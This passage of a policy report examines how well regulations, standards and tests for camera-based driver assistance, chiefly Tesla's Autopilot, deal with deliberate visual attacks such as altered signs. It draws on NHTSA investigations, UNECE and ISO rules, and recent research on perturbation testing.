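The investigation grew to cover Autopilot crashes in general. By August 2023, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency had reviewed 956 crashes that allegedly involved Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. For 109 crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. Where data on braking and steering survived, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

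Crashes in which the driver reacted late or not at all occurred with every version of Tesla's hardware. Tesla began removing radar only in 2021, so some of these cars presumably had radar as well as cameras and still crashed. At least 68 of the frontal crashes happened after the emergency-light update, but the published figures do not show how many involved emergency vehicles or which cars had the update.

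On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall for all models with Autopilot, acknowledging that its controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy:

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever. With this option, accidentally overriding the steering also turns off the speed control, so the car slows more noticeably.
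- Autopilot demanded more attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
- It monitored drivers more closely just after they engaged it.
- It suspended drivers for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the cabin camera was available.
- Warnings on the Model 3 and Model Y became larger and moved higher on the screen.

None of these changes affects what the cameras detect, so they could help against a visual attack only by making the driver more likely to notice the car's mistake in time.

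In April 2024, NHTSA closed the crash investigation because of the recall and opened a review of whether the remedy worked. By early May it had counted 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had apparently turned off the automatic steering accidentally while the speed control stayed on. These counts do not give a crash rate, and the agency asked Tesla for the miles driven with and without the remedy.

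NHTSA also tested the remedy at its own research centre and published the results, which outside bodies rarely do for a carmaker's fix. With the cabin camera covered, the agency could not identify a difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. The one-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving. Tesla had also adjusted the closer monitoring since the recall. NHTSA questioned why Tesla had left other updates, aimed at crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, out of the recall. No record has turned up that the agency has finished its review.

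### Updates for cameras that cannot see clearly

Software needs to detect when glare, fog or pulsed lamps have spoiled the camera's picture and warn the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns a failure of this function in Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024, covering an estimated 2.4 million cars, and closed this stage on 18 March 2026, apparently to move to a more advanced one. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the agency upgraded a Full Self-Driving investigation that month to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a potential recall, and expanded it to about 3.2 million cars. The investigation does not concern attacks, but software that fails to detect ordinary poor visibility is unlikely to detect a deliberately spoiled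 picture.

Tesla sent out updates to improve how Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app, detects obstacles and cameras blocked by snow or condensation. NHTSA closed its investigation of the feature in April 2026, partly because the crashes had happened at low speed and injured no one, so the closure is weak evidence of how much the detection improved. The agency added that closing the case did not mean there was no defect.

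## Safety rules and tests

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an approval authority checks a new vehicle type against regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) before the maker may sell it. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cybersecurity, and Regulation 156 covers software updates. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", the UNECE term for Level 2. In the United States, which does not take part in this scheme, carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards. China has national standards. Carmakers also use voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

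None of the binding rules in the table mentions altered signs, projected images or light aimed at a camera. Only NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance does, and manufacturers don't have to follow it.

| Rule or standard | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover deliberate visual attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155: cybersecurity | Binding; latest supplement in force since January 2025 | Not by name, but the maker must assess "any other relevant risk" |
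| UN Regulation 156: software updates | Binding | No |
| UN Regulation 171: driver control assistance | In force since September 2024; further amendments proposed in 2026 | Not by name, but the maker must consider cyber-attacks that affect safety |
| ISO/SAE 21434: cybersecurity engineering | Voluntary, published in 2021 | Not by name, but its risk method can include them |
| ISO 21448: hazards without a malfunction | Voluntary, published in 2022 | No, it excludes cybersecurity threats |
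| ISO/PAS 8800: AI in road vehicles | Voluntary, published in 2024 | Its scope covers errors of AI components, not attackers |
| FMVSS 127: US automatic braking standard | Adopted in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029; the industry has challenged it in court | No |
| NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance | Non-binding, 2022 edition | Yes, as a recommendation |
| China's GB 44495: vehicle cybersecurity | Binding for new vehicle types since January 2026 | Not by name |

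### Cybersecurity rules and intrusion

Regulation 155 defines cyber security as the protection of vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A camera is an electronic component, but it is unclear from the text whether tape on a road sign is a cyber threat to the camera.

The regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, and two of them come close to covering visual attacks. The first is interference with sensors, which is grouped with threats to remote keys and other wireless functions. The prescribed countermeasure is security controls on systems with remote access. The second is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor, and the countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. Neither countermeasure helps against a sticker, because the attacker never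 has access to the car.

The list also includes information from untrusted sources and requires the car to verify that messages are authentic, but a painted sign has no digital signature to verify. A supplement that came into force in January 2024 was meant to improve the examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. The current examples are all false messages, such as those from other vehicles or navigation satellites. Comparing data from different sources, which the list also suggests, would help against some visual attacks, but UNECE lists it under tampering with a vehicle's monitoring records.

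A strict approval authority could still ask about signs. The manufacturer must do an "exhaustive" risk assessment that goes beyond the list, and must find another countermeasure if the listed ones don't fit a risk. The authority can refuse approval if the assessment falls short. But the manufacturer first judges what is relevant, and the authority keeps proprietary details confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any approved car's assessment includes a visual attack. Manufacturers must also report new cyber-attacks to the authority at least once a year, but a company that does not regard a sticker as a cyber-attack would not report sticker attacks.

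Recent proposals suggest that regulators still think mainly about what connects to the car. In May 2026, a UNECE working party had a proposal before it to exempt ordinary equipment that plugs into a vehicle only for power, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Regulation 156 governs how a manufacturer prepares, records and delivers software updates. If a manufacturer retrained a sign detector, the regulation would require it to check whether the change affects the car's approval, but it does not require the retraining itself. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, identifies ISO 24089 as the closest voluntary standard to Regulation 156 and says that Regulation 155 maps closely to ISO/SAE 21434.

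China's GB 44495 resembles Regulation 155. Its technical requirements cover digital routes into the car, namely external connections, communications, software updates and data. In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which is planned to take effect in 2027.

NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) recommends that manufacturers consider the manipulation of sensor signals, such as modified road signs, blinded cameras and inputs that cause false detections. It does not prescribe a test or a level of resistance, and manufacturers do not have to show that they followed the advice.

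### Safety rules and accidental conditions

Safety engineers divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262, the older standard on functional safety, covers faults such as a broken wire or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but still create a hazard, such as a camera that misreads a sign in low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such errors, estimate how often they occur in traffic and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach to learned models, whose errors may come from gaps in the training data.

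This approach works poorly against an attacker because it depends on how often a condition occurs by chance. Suppose a detector misreads a speed limit only when dirt forms a particular pattern, which happens on one sign in ten million. A driver who passes 50 signs a day would meet that pattern about once in 550 years, and engineers might reasonably accept the risk. An attacker who discovers the pattern can put it on a sign on a busy road the next morning. The detector's weakness is the same in both cases, but ISO 21448 covers only the accidental one and leaves attacks to the cybersecurity standards, whose users mostly look for intrusion.

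Under Regulation 171, an authority assessing a Level 2 system must confirm that the manufacturer has considered both cyber-attacks that affect safety and situations in which a fault-free system misunderstands its surroundings. A manufacturer could deal with a taped sign under either heading. It could also argue that the sign belongs under neither, because taping it is deliberate but doesn't involve breaking into the system. The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle. This supports Mobileye's objection that a sign may fool people too, but only if the sign does fool them.

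Some of the regulation's requirements affect what an attack could do. If the system determines a new speed limit below its current maximum speed, it must automatically lower that maximum, so a counterfeit 20 km/h sign could slow the car unless the manufacturer adds the optional step of asking the driver to confirm the change. For most increases, the manufacturer decides how the system responds and documents it. The car must not assist above the country's highest speed limit. A similar cap in the United States would not have stopped the attack with the taped 85 mph sign, because a toll road in Texas has that limit.

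Steering has limits as well. UNECE caps the sideways jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration builds up, at 5 m/s³ averaged over half a second. For cars, the sideways acceleration that the maker specifies for lane keeping may not exceed 3 m/s². While the jerk is constant, the sideways offset of a car that starts out straight is:

offset = jerk × time³ / 6

After 0.6 seconds the acceleration reaches 3 m/s² and the car has moved 18 cm sideways. If the acceleration then stays constant, a Toyota RAV4 in the middle of its lane reaches the line after about 0.7 seconds on a narrow local road, with 28.5 cm to spare, and after about one second on an American highway, with 73.5 cm to spare. A car following false lane lines could leave its lane before most drivers react, without exceeding either figure. The regulation also requires the system's actions to remain controllable, with allowance for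 the driver's reaction time, so the outcome would depend on how strictly the authority applied that requirement to a false lane line.

### Rating a strip of tape

ISO/SAE 21434 helps engineers decide which attacks deserve attention. They rate how feasible an attack is and how bad its consequences would be, then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5. To rate feasibility, engineers can use one method the standard suggests, which assigns points for five things an attacker needs, with more points for greater difficulty. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

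The table rates three versions of McAfee's taped speed limit sign attack to show how much the rating depends on the assumptions. In the first, someone copies the published tape alteration. In the second, a technically skilled person uses a public detector and a test car to develop a new alteration for a newer car within a month. The third is the same except that the work takes five months.

| Factor | Copy the published tape | New alteration, one month | New alteration, five months |
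|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 1 | 12 | 25 |
| Feasibility | High | High | Very low |

Time has the largest effect on the rating. The four extra months move it from the top of the scale to the bottom, although the resulting sign could be equally dangerous. An analyst has little basis for choosing between the two ratings, since nobody knows how long it will take to find a working pattern for an unfamiliar car. Most of the patterns Wang and colleagues tried on their four cars failed, but two worked without any adjustment to the car.

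The other judgements matter less but can still change the result. If the analyst decides that the attacker needs confidential details of the detector, the one-month attack gains 7 points and its feasibility drops to medium. If the attacker wants to reach a particular car at a particular moment, the opportunity is rated difficult, which adds 9 points and makes the feasibility low. Treating the test car as standard equipment lowers the five-month total to 21, which also gives a low feasibility.

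Publishing an attack makes it easier for others to carry out. A manufacturer could have rated the feasibility of the tape attack very low before February 2020 and would have had to rate it high afterwards. Regulation 155 now requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current and monitor cars already on the road, so a published attack should prompt a new rating.

The engineer also describes the possible damage and rates its severity. A car that accelerates towards 85 mph in a 35 mph zone could kill someone, which is the most severe category. In the standard's example matrix, severe harm gives a risk of 5 if the attack's feasibility is high and 2 if it is very low. But if the engineer assumes that the driver notices and brakes, the damage is a moment of speeding and the risk is 1, however easy the attack. The rating can therefore depend entirely on this assumption, which is Tesla's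 main defence of its system.

ISO/SAE 21434 also offers a simpler method that rates an attack's feasibility by its route, from highest for attacks over a network to lowest for those that need physical access. Putting tape on a sign needs physical access, but anyone can reach a public sign, unlike the inside of a locked car. An engineer who followed this method mechanically would give one of the cheapest attacks in this field the lowest feasibility rating.

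### What approval and consumer tests measure

Approval tests mostly check whether a system works under defined conditions. The EU's approval for speed assistance includes tests with undamaged standard signs and a long drive on public roads, during which the car must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance. The drive measures ordinary reliability well, but the car is unlikely to encounter an altered sign along the way.

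Euro NCAP, the European body that gives cars safety star ratings, tests whether cars warn the driver or brake in time when driven towards dummy vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It also awards points for giving drivers speed limit information. The dummies have a standard appearance so that results from different laboratories are comparable. The 2026 protocols reward systems that cope with variations on the standard scenarios, which makes it harder to tune a car to the test. However, these variations imitate ordinary traffic, and the protocols include no tests with altered signs, projected pedestrians or lamps aimed at the camera.

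FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false braking. The car must not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, or when it drives between two parked cars. These tests come closest to an appearing attack, but they imitate common causes of false braking. A steel plate is mainly a problem for radar because it reflects radar signals strongly, so a car that ignores the plate may still brake for a picture of a pedestrian.

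### Camera failures without an attacker

US federal law also allows NHTSA to seek a recall of cars already on sale if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. The agency does not have to decide whether the cause is a security flaw, a programming error or a limitation of the camera. In February 2022, it opened an investigation of about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking, which drivers could file without explaining what the cars had mistaken for an obstacle.

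NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency asked whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor for its cameras and respond appropriately. The investigation has been at the engineering-analysis stage since March 2026 and does not seem to have led to a recall yet.

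The same reasoning could apply to a deliberate attack. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep through its internet connection, although the company knew of no real-world victim. A demonstration can therefore be enough to prompt a recall. However, the Jeep had a specific flaw that a software update could fix. With a fooled camera, NHTSA would have to decide how well a detector should resist attacks, without a standard that sets a level.

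Investigations also depend on evidence from crashes and complaints. Police and drivers can usually report fog after a crash, but a projected lane line that caused one may be gone, and the driver may report only that the car swerved. If attacks on a defect are rare or go unrecognised, the defect might never produce enough complaints to open a case.

### What a test against an attacker would need

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared 72 accidental disturbances of camera and lidar data, such as simulated rain, blur and missing lidar points, at several strengths. They first applied the disturbances to recorded drives and measured how much the software's output changed. They then replayed the recordings on a Volkswagen Passat's computers to check that the disturbances could be computed fast enough. Last, they added them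 to the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings.

The recordings predicted the road results poorly. The correlation between steering error on recordings and failure rate on the road was 0.56 (1 would mean the same ranking) for the camera system, a small network that turns images into steering commands. None of the five worst cases on the recordings was among the five worst on the road. For example, simulated raindrops produced about 3.5 times the average steering error of a glass-like blur on the recordings. On the road, the car completed the route with the strongest raindrops but oversteered and failed at the three strongest levels of blur.

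Each steering error changes what the camera sees next, but a recording stays the same whatever the software does. A test of resistance to attacks therefore has to measure what the moving car displays or does.

These results come from one car, one street and research software, and the disturbances were digital and accidental. The study still shows that repeated closed-loop tests on a real car are practical. It took more than 48 hours of driving over several months.

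An adversarial test also needs a rule about which alterations are fair. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) provides one for simulated disturbances. Three people independently increased each effect until they could no longer confidently tell from the picture how to drive, and the researchers set the maximum just below that point. For altered signs, a panel could look at each one from a moving car, and testers would use only those that nearly everyone read correctly. This would answer the objection that the sign would have confused a person too.

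Three runs per condition, as in Wang and colleagues' study, are too few, because an attack that usually works can still fail all three. If an attack succeeds in none of n independent runs, the highest success rate p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level follows from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A car has to pass 29 runs without a failure before testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 10% of the time. Testing each sign in three kinds of light and at three speeds would take 261 runs per sign and car, or about 13 hours at 20 runs an hour. Ten signs would take 130 hours per car. Testers would also have to spread the runs over several days, because runs on one afternoon share the same light and the same printed sign and so aren't fully independent.

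Testers can reduce the work by starting with the strongest version of each disturbance and trying weaker ones only if the car fails, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did. They can also search in simulation first. Leonhard and colleagues' tool runs up to 7,500 simulated drives of 30 seconds each, using earlier results to find combinations of road and disturbance that are likely to cause failures. At 20 runs an hour, the same search on a real car would take 375 hours. Testers cannot reproduce a carmaker's closed software in simulation unless the carmaker takes part, so without its help simulation can only suggest which patterns to print.

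Because an attacker needs only one pattern that works, testers should report the worst result rather than the average, along with the effort it took to find, such as 40 hours with the car and 50 patterns tried. The hours would also give engineers a measured value for the time factor in the ISO/SAE 21434 rating, which they now have to guess.

The consequences of a perception error can be measured separately from the attack that causes it. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, skipped the sensors and fed six kinds of false information straight into the control software of simulated cars crossing a junction with no traffic lights. In 18,356 simulations, about half of them without any false information, five kinds, including missed vehicles, nonexistent vehicles and delayed information, significantly raised the odds of a collision.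 The sixth, a position error that grew steadily in a straight line, brought the cars closer together but did not significantly raise the odds. A carmaker could use the same method to find out what its car does after missing a stop sign, without first finding a pattern that hides the sign. The simulated cars had no human driver, so a study of Level 2 systems would also need human supervisors who do not know when the error will come.

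The test also needs comparison runs. Each car should pass unaltered signs in the same light and at the same speed, to show whether it misses ordinary signs too, for example at dusk. A sign with random tape of the same size would show whether the design matters or any damage has the same effect. Testers comparing two software versions can alternate them so that a change in the weather affects both, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did with their original and retrained networks. On the street where both networks had been trained, the original failed in 11 of 12 drives in wet, muddy, sunny and rain-spotted conditions, and the retrained one failed in none.

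Testers would have to include cars with systems from several suppliers and record each car's software version. A regulator could obtain the suppliers' names, which independent researchers usually can't. It would also have to keep some of the test patterns secret and replace them regularly, because a carmaker that knew them could train its detector to handle those and few others. If an update changed the detector, the old results would no longer apply, and testers would have to repeat the tests with at least the patterns that had worked before.
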